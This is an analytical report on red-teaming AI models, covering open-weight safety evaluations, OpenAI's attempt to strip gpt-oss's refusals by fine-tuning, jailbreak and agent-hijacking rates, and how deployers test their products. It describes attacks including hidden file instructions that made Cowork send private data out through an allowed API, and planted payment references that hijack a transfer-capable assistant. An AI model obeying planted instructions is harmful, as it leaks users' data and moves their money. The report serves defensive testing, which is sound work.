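Other developers rely on fixed collections of prompts. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 describes several public ones, including 300 prompts that combine harmful requests with a well-known family of jailbreaks, and the 1,725 items of WildGuard-Test. The classifier that graded the answers, WildGuard, comes from the same research paper as WildGuard-Test, so a kind of harm that their makers overlooked could be missing from both the questions and the grading.

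*K2-V2* (2025), which describes a model unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, reports a broader test of 14,700 samples from 72 datasets, with safety rates above 95% in most categories. This is good coverage for modest resources, but the test is static, and Kimi K2's pass rate on criminal subjects fell from 100% to 56% when the attack could develop over a conversation.

Cohere sells models to businesses and chooses its tests accordingly. *Command A* (2025) describes tests of whether the model treats people differently when demographic details change, and whether it follows a customer's choice between two safety settings, contextual and strict. Cohere counts correct answers as well as correct refusals. Its testers red-teamed an earlier Cohere model to find requests that a model might refuse needlessly, and kept the results as a test set. A small team can easily reuse old findings this way.

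Some companies leave gaps in what they publish about their testing. Moonshot names no outside tester in its account of Kimi K2's safety evaluation. The AI Agent Index found no published safety evaluations or third-party tests for Kimi OK Computer, one of Moonshot's agents. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no benchmark results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards. These companies may still have tested in private, so customers should ask them before relying on their models.

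### What changes when anyone can download the model

All the models in Moonshot's comparison have open weights, which changes what a test needs to cover. A company that offers a model only through its own service can add filters, watch for misuse and close accounts, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these safeguards. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rates the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and as superior when combined with DeepSeek's risk control system. Only the moderate rating applies to a downloaded copy run without that system, so the developer should test the model without its product safeguards and base the release decision on that result.

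The developer also can't recall copies that people have downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but the old copies will keep working, and it may never learn how people use them. The chance of fixing a weakness in a downloaded copy (part of d in the ranking formula) falls to almost nothing on release day, so testers have to find severe weaknesses before then for the findings to be of much use.

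Users can retrain an open-weight model or alter its internals to remove its refusals. DeepSeek acknowledges this risk for R1. CAISI calls its prompt-based results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because someone who removes the refusals doesn't need a jailbreak. OpenAI argues in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that tests of an open-weight model should include a reasonable range of changes an attacker could make.

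Prompt-based tests are still worth running, especially for prompt injection, because users have good reason to keep protections against it. A firm that runs an email assistant on a downloaded model needs to know how easily a stranger's message can take over the assistant, and the model's developer is well placed to test this. Jailbreak tests also show how much help a model gives people who lack the skill or patience to modify it.

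### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most thorough published attempt to account for an attacker's modifications in testing comes from a frontier developer, OpenAI. Before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as they could. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticised earlier open-weight releases for estimating harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, since a determined attacker would modify the model.

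The researchers imagined an attacker who couldn't train such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. They played this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it noticeably less capable. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, with access to suitable software tools.

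The training made a large difference in biology, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

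In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. The released model never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general faults such as giving up too early. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

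OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model had not reached High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues found that another open-weight model already matched or came close to gpt-oss's scores on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI designed this test, ran it and judged the result, although SecureBio supplied some of the evaluations. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools were basic, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. They didn't give competing models the same training, so they underestimated the worst those models could do. The comparison with o3 is also out of date, as CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

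Few smaller developers could repeat the study, which required computing power, a mature training system, specialist data and people able to judge the answers. For one new biology test, OpenAI recruited 12 experts with doctorates just to measure how well humans would do.

### What independent testers found

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four from US developers on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and ones CAISI built with universities and federal agencies. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on US frontier models to follow planted malicious instructions. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent scam emails, ran malicious software and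 passed on users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through the developers' services. This is the right way to test what people get when they download DeepSeek's models, but the results may not apply to people who use DeepSeek's own app.

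CAISI is also not neutral. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". His remarks don't make CAISI's measurements wrong, but they are a good reason to compare those measurements with other evaluators' results.

| Tested by | Model | Attack | Harmful responses |
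|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek R1-0528 | A common jailbreak | 94% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 96 jailbreak prompts | 39.6% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning mode | The same 96 prompts | 25.0% |
| *ForesightSafety Bench* | DeepSeek V3.2 | Several jailbreak methods | 9.6% |
| *ForesightSafety Bench* | DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | The same methods | 45.3% |

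The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) supports CAISI's broad conclusion that some DeepSeek models were easy to jailbreak, since a Microsoft model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, failed on only 2.1% of the same prompts. But R1-0528's failure rate was less than half of CAISI's figure, presumably because the requests and jailbreaks were different, so the ranking is more useful to a buyer than the percentage.

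*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale gave harmful answers to 11.7% of requests without a jailbreak, compared with 0.3% for V3.2, another version of the same model. An academic study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, and raised the possibility that training a model to reason can weaken its safety.

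Among CAISI's later reports, the evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 give no jailbreak or hijacking results. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives both, and some are favourable to the Chinese model. For each model and task, CAISI used practice scenarios to pick the best of 31 public hijacking attacks, then ran that attack on new scenarios. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. When software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed US ones. That second test is weaker evidence because it used only one malicious task.

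Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with hacking depended on how the request looked. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. A developer that tested only openly malicious requests would have thought the safeguards were much stronger.

### A team of forty near the frontier

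The forty-person team with a near-frontier open-weight model faces the same threats as a frontier developer but has a start-up's budget. The case for basing its testing on the model's capability rather than the company's headcount is that a cyberattack harms its victim just as much when the model's developer is small. Exempting small companies from some legal duties doesn't make their models less capable, either. If anything, open weights call for more testing before release, because the team can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. An opinion article in Just Security, a US law and policy site, similarly proposes a common standard for every model, "large or small, open-weight or closed". It argues that no Chinese model would come close to passing, though GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks suggests that at least part of such a standard is achievable.

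A small company may not be able to pay for the full study. If it spends $15 million a year, $1 million of computing, the low end of the range that Wallace and colleagues assumed for their attacker, would take a fifteenth of its budget, and hiring biologists would add to that. Even Moonshot left some capability results out of the Kimi K2 report because the evaluations were too expensive. Requiring the full study from everyone might leave open-weight development to the richest companies, which would be a loss to researchers and to firms that need to run a model on their own computers.

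The team may also say that its model adds little danger because the original model is already public. This is a fair point if true, but the team's aim was to make the original more capable, so it should run the same tests of dangerous capabilities on both models, with refusals removed. This comparison takes much less work than OpenAI's study because the team doesn't have to find the limit of each model's capabilities.

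Shared test sets reduce the cost further. ExploitBench is public, and AgentDojo, a free framework from ETH Zurich, tests for hijacking in a simulated office, travel service, messaging app and bank. CAISI has used AgentDojo for its own experiments. If a model has seen the public questions in training, it will look more dangerous than it is on a capability test, which at least errs on the side of caution, but it will look safer than it is on a safety test. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched recent US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but looked about eight months behind the frontier on CAISI's own selection. The team should therefore choose its tests before it sees any scores.

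A team can also save money by relying on results for similar models, but only for some questions. If a better-funded group has already retrained the original model to find its worst case, the team can start from that result and measure what its own training added. It can't reuse the original's refusal or hijacking scores, as the difference between the two versions of DeepSeek V3.2 shows, but those tests are cheap to repeat.

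For the most serious threats, the team needs outside help, and a staged release gives outsiders time to provide it. Moonshot made its next major model, Kimi K3, available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if directed to and given initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

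Moonshot has since published the weights, TechInformed reports. It may have considered the findings and judged the risk acceptable, since K3 was well behind the leading models and the simulated network had no active defenders. But eleven days is very little time to test a model, let alone retrain it and test it again. The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. A staged release protects people only if the developer is willing to postpone the second stage. The forty-person team should announce in advance which results would make it postpone that stage.

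Public institutes have limited capacity and their own priorities, so the team can't count on their help. If the team's comparison shows no meaningful gain over public models, it can reasonably release the weights after testing for hijacking and ordinary misuse. If its model is well ahead of them in biology or hacking, someone has to run a worst-case test before it releases the weights. If nobody will, the team should keep the weights and offer the model through its own service, where it can use filters and close accounts, even though it would lose some users.

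"No meaningful gain" needs a fixed point of comparison. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could each add only a little and still reach a dangerous level together. If ten developers each improve on the previous model by three points on a test of dangerous knowledge, the tenth model is 30 points above the starting point, though each developer could truthfully say it had changed very little. The team should also set an absolute level above which it won't release the weights, even if another open-weight model has already come close to it. Closed models also don't stay ahead for long. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, no publicly evaluated model could solve any task in one of its sets of long hacking tasks at the end of 2025. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 now has too.

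## How firms test products built on another company's model

Firms that adopt generative AI usually use another company's model. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), most of the surveyed organisations already using the technology accessed a model through its developer's programming interface (API), and few hosted or fine-tuned one. Firms that use a model this way have to work out which risks come from the model and which come from their own product.

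### What a deployer inherits and what it adds

A deployer inherits the model's knowledge, its refusal training and any filters the maker runs on the API. It also inherits the model's weaknesses, so a published jailbreak for the model may well work on every product built on it.

Suppose an eight-person start-up offers a budgeting assistant that reads customers' bank transactions, answers questions about their spending and moves money into savings. The start-up has added its own instructions, private financial data and a tool that makes transfers. It has also given strangers a way to reach the model, because anyone who pays a customer can write a payment reference that the assistant will read. The model's maker is unlikely to have tested this route.

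A firm's users may also differ from the model maker's. Anthropic's consumer app accepts only adults, but a start-up building on Anthropic's model might sign up 15-year-olds with their first bank accounts. Anthropic requires business customers who serve minors to add safeguards.

### The argument for relying on the maker

The start-up's founders may wonder why they should test at all, when the maker has spent far more on testing than they ever could. Their argument would be:

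1. The maker tested the same version that the product uses.
2. It tested the attacks and harms that matter for this product.
3. The product adds no new route to harm.
4. The maker's results therefore apply to the product, and further testing would find little.

This makes some sense. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that one contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours attacking the model's cyber safeguards and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. The ten-person email firm had less time than that for all its testing. A small firm that tried to repeat the work would probably do it worse and have no time left for anything else.

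### Whether the maker tested the same version

The first premise is harder to satisfy than it seems, because a version includes the instructions and safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. Anthropic, for example, tested Fable 5.1 both in its own app and through the API with no standing instructions.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | API without instructions | Anthropic's app |
|---|---|---|
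| Harmless replies to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Appropriate handling of long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |
| Appropriate handling of long conversations about child safety | 84% | 100% |
| Appropriate handling of long conversations about elections | 90% | 88% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |

On single harmful requests, the model failed about 11 times as often through the API as through the app. Anthropic tested the same model in the same reasoning mode both times, without its production filters, so the difference should come from the app's instructions. The self-harm figures have wide margins of error (14 points for the API and seven for the app), but the gap is too large for those to explain. Anthropic found a similar gap for Claude Opus 5 in July, at 69% and 90%.

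The app's scores may make it look slightly better than it is. Before launch, Anthropic edited the instructions to correct faults its experts had seen in testing, such as describing self-harm as an effective way to cope, so the improvement could be smaller in conversations unlike those the experts reviewed. The instructions made no clear difference to conversations about elections.

Neither column describes the budgeting assistant, which has its own instructions. These could work better than no instructions, or worse if they tell the model to be as accommodating as possible. The start-up can borrow from the instructions Anthropic publishes, but those change too. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a version dated 9 November that mentions Opus 5.5, a later model, so at least part of the text has changed since the July tests.

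A product may also use more than one model. When certain filters block a request to Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's products, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Closely related models can differ greatly in how easily they are hijacked. In Anthropic's browser tests without extra safeguards, prompt injections succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 3.70% on Opus 5. Deployers should ask the maker whether their requests could go to another model and, if so, test that model too.

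### Whether the maker tested the attacks that matter

The second premise holds best for harms that nearly every product should prevent, such as help with weapons or malicious software. It is much weaker for harms that depend on the deployer's business. A model's maker can't test whether a bank's assistant will wrongly agree to waive a fee, because it doesn't know which fees the bank's staff may waive.

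The model developer's tests may also not cover the language customers use. Anthropic ran its tests of single requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. If the budgeting assistant's customers write in Polish, the results may still apply, but the start-up would be assuming so. It could spend an afternoon with a Polish speaker checking whether the assistant refuses the same requests in Polish as in English.

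The maker and the deployer may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for security flaws in source code because this helps people defend their software. A start-up's budgeting assistant built on the model has no reason to do this, so a customer who gets the assistant to inspect the start-up's own code has found a problem, even though the model followed Anthropic's policy.

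### Whether the product adds a route to harm

The third premise fails for almost any product that gives the model private data and tools. VentureBeat describes an attack on Cowork, an Anthropic product that can work with files on a user's computer. The user connects a folder of confidential documents, and an attacker gets a file with hidden instructions into that folder. Cowork restricted which internet addresses the model could contact but allowed Anthropic's own API, which the attack used to send private data out. The security company PromptArmor showed that the attack worked with Claude Haiku and then with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

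Opus 4.5 had resisted prompt injection better than the other 12 models in Gray Swan's contest. It still leaked data here because the product gave it confidential files, text from an attacker and a way to send information out. Anthropic made both the model and the product, so a separate firm that knows less about the model should expect to make similar mistakes.

A deployer also can't assume it gets the safeguards in the maker's products. Anthropic's browser agent resisted every attack in the July tests with its strongest protection on, which scans incoming material for planted instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. The start-up should find out whether the API includes either check. If not, the 3.70% measured without them is probably a better guide than zero, although its product isn't a browser agent.

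Even if all three premises were true, the maker's results would still have to be good enough. A firm that built a wellbeing chatbot on the bare API would inherit the 60% score for conversations about self-harm. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress.

Relying on the model's maker is reasonable for a few products, such as an internal tool that rewrites paragraphs in English for adult employees and has no access to files or other software. An hour or two of checks may be enough for such a tool. The budgeting start-up can rely on the maker to test for weapons advice, but not to test payment references, transfers or customers' records.

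### How many firms test

The available surveys can't show what share of deployers attack their own products before release. Three of them come from companies that sell testing or security: Applause's *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026), Lakera's report and Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot*. The table gives a question relevant to testing from each.

| Survey | Who answered | Question and result | What the company sells |
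|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Over 1,000 people in software, testing, data and product jobs, some from its own community of testers | How has your AI testing budget changed? 9.9% of 1,097 had no dedicated budget | Testing by people it recruits |
| Lakera | 183 people from its professional network, mailing lists and players of its hacking game, Gandalf | How prepared are you for emerging threats? 15% described themselves as well prepared | AI security software |
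| Cobalt | 450 security leaders and practitioners | Has demand for generative AI outpaced your team's ability to manage its security? 36% said it had | Penetration tests |

Some of the other 90% in Applause's figure may only check whether their product works, which counts as AI testing but not as adversarial testing. In one of Applause's examples, a credit card company delayed a restaurant chatbot that misunderstood words such as "romantic", a fault that can appear in ordinary use. The 9.9% could still be testing and paying for it from a general software budget. Applause adds that not all teams do red teaming and that some leave it to the product's original developers.

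Lakera's survey comes closest to comparing firms by size. About one in five large enterprises rated themselves well prepared, while over 40% of mid-sized firms were underprepared. Many start-ups were underprepared, but a few gave themselves the highest ratings. These are opinions about readiness, and a start-up may rate itself highly because it has never looked for problems. The groups were also small. If the 183 respondents were divided evenly among the three sizes of firm, a result of 20% for one group would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

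All three companies benefit if readers conclude that most firms are unprepared. However, their samples could make firms look more prepared than they are, because people who play a hacking game or belong to a testing community probably care more about the subject than most people do. Lakera acknowledges that its respondents may be unusually security-conscious. A survey that asked a random sample of firms with AI products on the market what they had attacked and for how long would be far better evidence.

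Cobalt also has records of its own penetration tests, which are better evidence of what happens after a test. Its customers fixed 21% of the serious flaws found in applications that use language models, compared with 69% across all types of test. Cobalt suggests that customers fix the easy flaws and leave the complex ones, especially those that depend on the model's maker. The serious flaws they did fix took 19 days on average, the shortest time of any category, which is consistent with this explanation. These customers had all paid for a test, so the records can't show how many firms never test.

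### A small testing programme

The budgeting start-up could run a useful first round in about 40 hours. It should spend the first few hours mapping what the assistant can read, who can write that material and what the assistant can do. Customers write the questions, but the assistant also reads payment references written by strangers, as well as strangers' web pages if it looks up unfamiliar shops online. Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user, and this one does both.

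Next, before running the attacks, the start-up should remove any access the assistant doesn't need, so that nobody has to test it. If a stored list of shop names is good enough, the assistant can do without the web, which removes one way for planted instructions to get in and for data to get out. The software should allow transfers only to the customer's own savings account, regardless of the model's output. Each session should be able to open only one customer's records.

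The start-up can then use an open-source tool such as Promptfoo to test a copy of the whole product filled with invented customer records. The tool can run overnight, and an engineer can check the results in the morning.

People should spend the largest block of time, perhaps 15 hours, on what is specific to the product. For example, they could put instructions in payment references, or play a former partner who still has access to a joint account. They should also test the ordinary software around the model. The most common flaw in Cobalt's tests of these applications was SQL injection, an old attack in which a database treats user input as a command. It made up nearly 20% of findings, compared with 11.5% for prompt injection.

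When a test finds a flaw, the start-up should first look for a fix in its own code. It can apply the principle behind Anthropic's browser protection by checking incoming text for instructions and separately checking each transfer before it happens. If the customer has to approve a transfer, the approval screen should take the amount and destination from the payment system, because a hijacked model could misstate them. Similarly, Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that it isn't fair to expect people who don't program to spot suspicious actions. If only the model's maker can repair a flaw, the start-up can report it and switch off the affected feature in the meantime.

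The retest should also include a set of ordinary questions, because a filter could stop every planted instruction but also hide half the customer's transactions. The start-up should save the attacks and questions and rerun them whenever it changes the instructions, tools, data or model. If the maker offers a fixed version of the model, the start-up can keep using it until it has finished testing the new one. Because the saved attacks don't change, the start-up should also spend a few hours each round trying new ones.

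Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* describes a company that has automated much of this. ASAPP provides AI for other companies' customer interactions and uses Promptfoo to test for more than 50 types of vulnerability. Some of the tests try general jailbreaks, but many are aimed at what ASAPP has added to the model:

- poisoned documents in the collection that the AI consults;
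- personal data leaking from one customer's session into another's;
- tools that an attacker could use to explore an internal network;
- legal or business commitments that the AI has no authority to make.

ASAPP records the attack success rate for each model update so it can see, before customers rely on a new version, whether that version is easier to attack. This is the easiest part of its programme for a small firm to copy. ASAPP says its automated graders reduce human bias, but someone still has to check them for the kinds of error described earlier.

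The account comes from ASAPP's own announcement, which gives no success rates, hours or examples of flaws that the company fixed, and doesn't name the underlying models. It shows that a company can organise tests around its own documents, sessions and tools, but not how well those tests work.

### A bank and a start-up with the same model

Suppose the start-up has 5,000 customers and a bank with ten million launches a similar assistant on the same model. If the instructions and tools are alike, a planted payment reference should affect the model in much the same way in both products. If it hijacked the assistant for 0.2% of customers, it would affect ten people at the start-up and 20,000 at the bank.

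The bank therefore has reason to look for rarer failures. An attack that works on one customer in 10,000 would probably affect none of the start-up's customers, but about 1,000 of the bank's. By the rule of three, the bank would need 30,000 attempts without a success to conclude that the rate was below one in 10,000. Software can make that many attempts cheaply, but they would have to be varied enough to represent what criminals might send.

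| | Start-up | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Few connections, and one engineer may understand all of them | Security and fraud specialists, and money for outside testers |
| Main difficulty | Nobody may have the skills to test the database or the transfers | Older systems and many departments, so no single person knows everything the assistant can reach |
| Influence over the maker | Probably limited to public documents and ordinary support | May be able to negotiate for test results, logs and notice of changes |
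| Quickest response to a serious flaw | Switch off the feature the same day | Switch it off after agreement between several teams, unless they have arranged this in advance |
| Where extra hours should go | A few days of a specialist's time on customer records and transfers | Attacks by insiders, links between departments, and practice at detecting a live attack |

Lakera found that large enterprises reported more structure and better preparation than smaller firms, but also more incidents. This may be because they have more products to attack or are better at noticing incidents.

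Both firms need to test for access to other customers' data and for unauthorised transfers. The start-up can spend less on other tests because it has fewer customers and fewer connections to check. If it plans to grow quickly, it should base that spending on the number of customers it expects to have before the next round of testing.

The bank would gain less than the model's maker from spending heavily on attacking the model itself, because the bank can't retrain it. It should test the model enough to choose between suppliers and check the claims it relies on. Most of any further money would be better spent on testing its account, payment and staff systems, which no outside tester can reach without its permission.

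### What public rankings can replace

Public rankings, such as FAR.AI's leaderboard and Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker of December 2026, can save deployers some of the work of comparing models. A start-up with a few days for testing is unlikely to learn more from trying general jailbreaks than a specialist organisation learns from a large comparison. If two models suit its product equally well, the start-up can reasonably choose the one that better resists relevant attacks and spend its own testing time on the product.

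The deployer still has to check that the ranking measures the risks its product faces. A model that refuses weapons requests may readily follow planted instructions, so a jailbreak ranking is of limited use to the budgeting start-up. Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark is more relevant. According to Anthropic, the latest version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and covers data theft, unintended payments, destroyed data and compromised systems.

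Scores on that benchmark depend partly on factors other than the models. As in the earlier version, other developers' models may have had safeguards that the Claude models lacked. The attacks come from contests, and the models targeted in those contests usually do worse because entrants tailored attacks to them. A small difference in rank is therefore a poor reason to choose a more expensive model.

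The start-up can't learn from a ranking of models whether its software lets one customer open another's records, or whether a payment reference can trigger a transfer. Opus 4.5 did well in the contest, but that didn't protect Cowork's users from the planted file. The start-up may consider changing models because of a ranking, but it would have to run its saved attacks on the new model before switching.

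## Deadlines, authority and whether findings delay a release

How an organisation divides authority and responsibility for a release affects a test before anyone chooses an attack. The budgeting start-up can switch off transfers the day somebody finds a flaw in them, if the founders agree. In a larger company, one manager may set the launch date, another may decide whether a finding is serious, and a different team may have to fix it.

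Under the ranking formula, a deadline can distort that choice. The ten-person email firm put d, the chance that a test leads to a fix, at 0.6 for leaked mail, which made that test worth $3,000 an hour. Suppose the repair would take three weeks, the launch is in one week and nobody will postpone it. If d falls to 0.1, the test is worth only $500 an hour, less than the $800 for offensive output. The team would then test for offensive output first, although a leak would be just as likely and harmful as before. If the team could delay the launch, or release the assistant without the risky feature, it would have good reason to keep the leak test first.

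### Pressure on testers in China

Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li looked for this kind of pressure in their interviews for *Organization Matters* with 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. Two of them took part in a pilot. Of the 15 in the main study, six worked on the risks of their own technology company's AI, two worked for outside testing firms, two were on government projects and five were university researchers.

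Testing usually came late. Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then, a finding about the system's basic design could mean expensive rework and a missed deadline. One outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the testers should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. The blue team defends the system and often includes its developers.

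Another outsourced tester worked on weather prediction software. His team generated fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought might be useful for promotion on social media. The team also found a way to pause the sensors linked to the AI system. The managers became furious and ordered an end to the attacks, and the team disabled the monitoring features that the attacks needed. This could block the attacks but didn't fix the underlying flaw, which the defenders had no means of repairing, according to the tester.

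Managers can also limit a test by deciding in advance what counts as a failure. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four testers divided a keyword list among themselves and discussed nothing else. Testers can easily check outputs against such a list, but a chatbot could talk a pensioner into a fraudulent investment without using any word on it. When the researchers asked participants whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to the customers of a shopping platform.

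An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety. She explained that regulators were unlikely to single it out and that being the safest would make the product worse for customers. A keyword list suits that aim because the company only has to avoid the failures a regulator is likely to punish.

Eleven of the 15 main participants had high hopes for automated testing tools but didn't rely on the ones available. They complained that the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly or didn't fit their needs. One tester did use ChatGPT to rewrite a small amount of convincing misinformation into many versions. His whole team adopted the method and soon began to lead the exercises instead of the defenders. The study appeared in November 2025, before GPT-Red and some of the other systems described earlier, so its participants might judge today's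 tools differently.

In one case, an outside standard seems to have helped the testers because it came from Apple, which a product director can't overrule the way they can overrule a colleague. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and makeup said early results weren't good enough for Apple's App Store, which put the company under a lot of pressure.

The interviews are good evidence that such pressure exists and of how it works, but the figures of 11 and four can't be used to estimate how many Chinese companies test late. The researchers found participants through social networks and personal recommendations, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The participants' managers might also describe these disputes differently.

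### One participant's view of smaller companies

*Organization Matters* also claims that smaller firms and late entrants often neglect red teaming in order to compete. The evidence comes mainly from one participant, the same e-commerce engineer. She said that Microsoft could emphasise security because it was already a market leader, while companies trying to catch up cared about avoiding mistakes and keeping their users. She added that Baidu, which had entered the market early and built relationships with the government, didn't need to worry about getting specialised AI chips.

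Her account gives a plausible reason for neglecting testing. If a company has too few chips to train a competitive model, each hour of computing spent on testing delays the product. But she was describing other companies as well as her own, and the researchers didn't compare what small and large companies tested. They recorded the size of most participants' red teams, which ranged from four to 50 people, but that doesn't show the size of the company, because one with thousands of employees could have a red team of four.

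The claim also combines company size with late entry to the market, but a late entrant can be very large. If the race to catch up is the real cause, a rich company that is behind might test less than a small one with no close rival. The interviews can't separate these two explanations.

### Testing early or late

Other practitioners prefer to test late. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. Most of the practitioners thought red teaming worked best before release but after other assessments. One pointed out that by then the team knows exactly what the product is for and who will use it. Another saw red teaming as a search for problems that nobody has considered, which is wasteful if routine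 checks haven't yet found the obvious ones.

Ren, Cheon and Li recommend testing throughout development, because a late finding costs more to fix and makes the tester look like a troublemaker. Late testing shows more accurately how the product will behave, but early testing gives the company more options for responding to the results. The budgeting start-up, for example, should check whether one customer can open another's records as soon as the database works, since the repair could affect everything built on it. It can leave the exact wording of the assistant's refusals until the end.

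A late test is still useful if the schedule leaves time to act on the findings. If the longest likely repair takes ten working days and the retest takes two, testing has to finish at least 12 working days before launch. If it finishes the day before, the company can only postpone the launch, remove a feature or accept the flaw.

Cost also affects how often a company tests. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team ran full red-teaming exercises only for major releases. Repeating them for every small change to a model's settings would be expensive and slow down experiments. This makes sense if the team at least reruns its saved attacks on minor updates, since an update can unintentionally make the model worse.

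Singh and colleagues also want red teams to examine the organisation as well as the model. They cite research on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which found that ordinary working routines had contributed to the disasters. A red team that followed this advice might ask who can approve a new data connection, or what happens when someone reports a severe finding on a Friday evening. It could find that the only person able to switch off the product is on holiday, which prompting the model would not reveal. The public events had a related limitation, because participants could test companies' existing systems but had no say in how those systems were built.

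### The people who do the testing

A tester's job security affects whether anyone hears about a serious problem. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues argue in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that employees have steadier jobs than outsourced workers but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming task. Confidentiality agreements may also stop them from raising concerns publicly. Outsourced workers often have less protection, and responsibility for their conditions is harder to trace when a contractor spreads small tasks across several countries. The essay, from Microsoft Research, draws on earlier work about digital labour, not on a new study of red teams.

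In one government project described in the interviews in China, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team in the interviews consisted of four part-time interns. Junior testers can lose an argument about a flaw even when they are right, particularly if the engineers who disagree with them will help decide whether they get permanent jobs.

Adversarial testing can also harm testers. To test for harassment, a tester may have to think like a harasser, invent a plan and then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with social media content moderation, where some workers have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Testers also risk moral injury, the distress caused by acting against one's own values, even in a simulation. Little research had studied red teamers directly when the essay appeared, so the comparison with moderators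 is partly an inference.

Most companies in the Chinese interviews offered testers no formal psychological support. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, after some men said it was affecting their lives outside work. Managers thought the women were less likely to quit. This account comes mainly from one woman, and only two of the participants were women, so it can't show how common the practice is. A company testing a therapy chatbot gave more support to the users who helped with its tests, arranging for a counsellor to see anyone who showed signs of distress.

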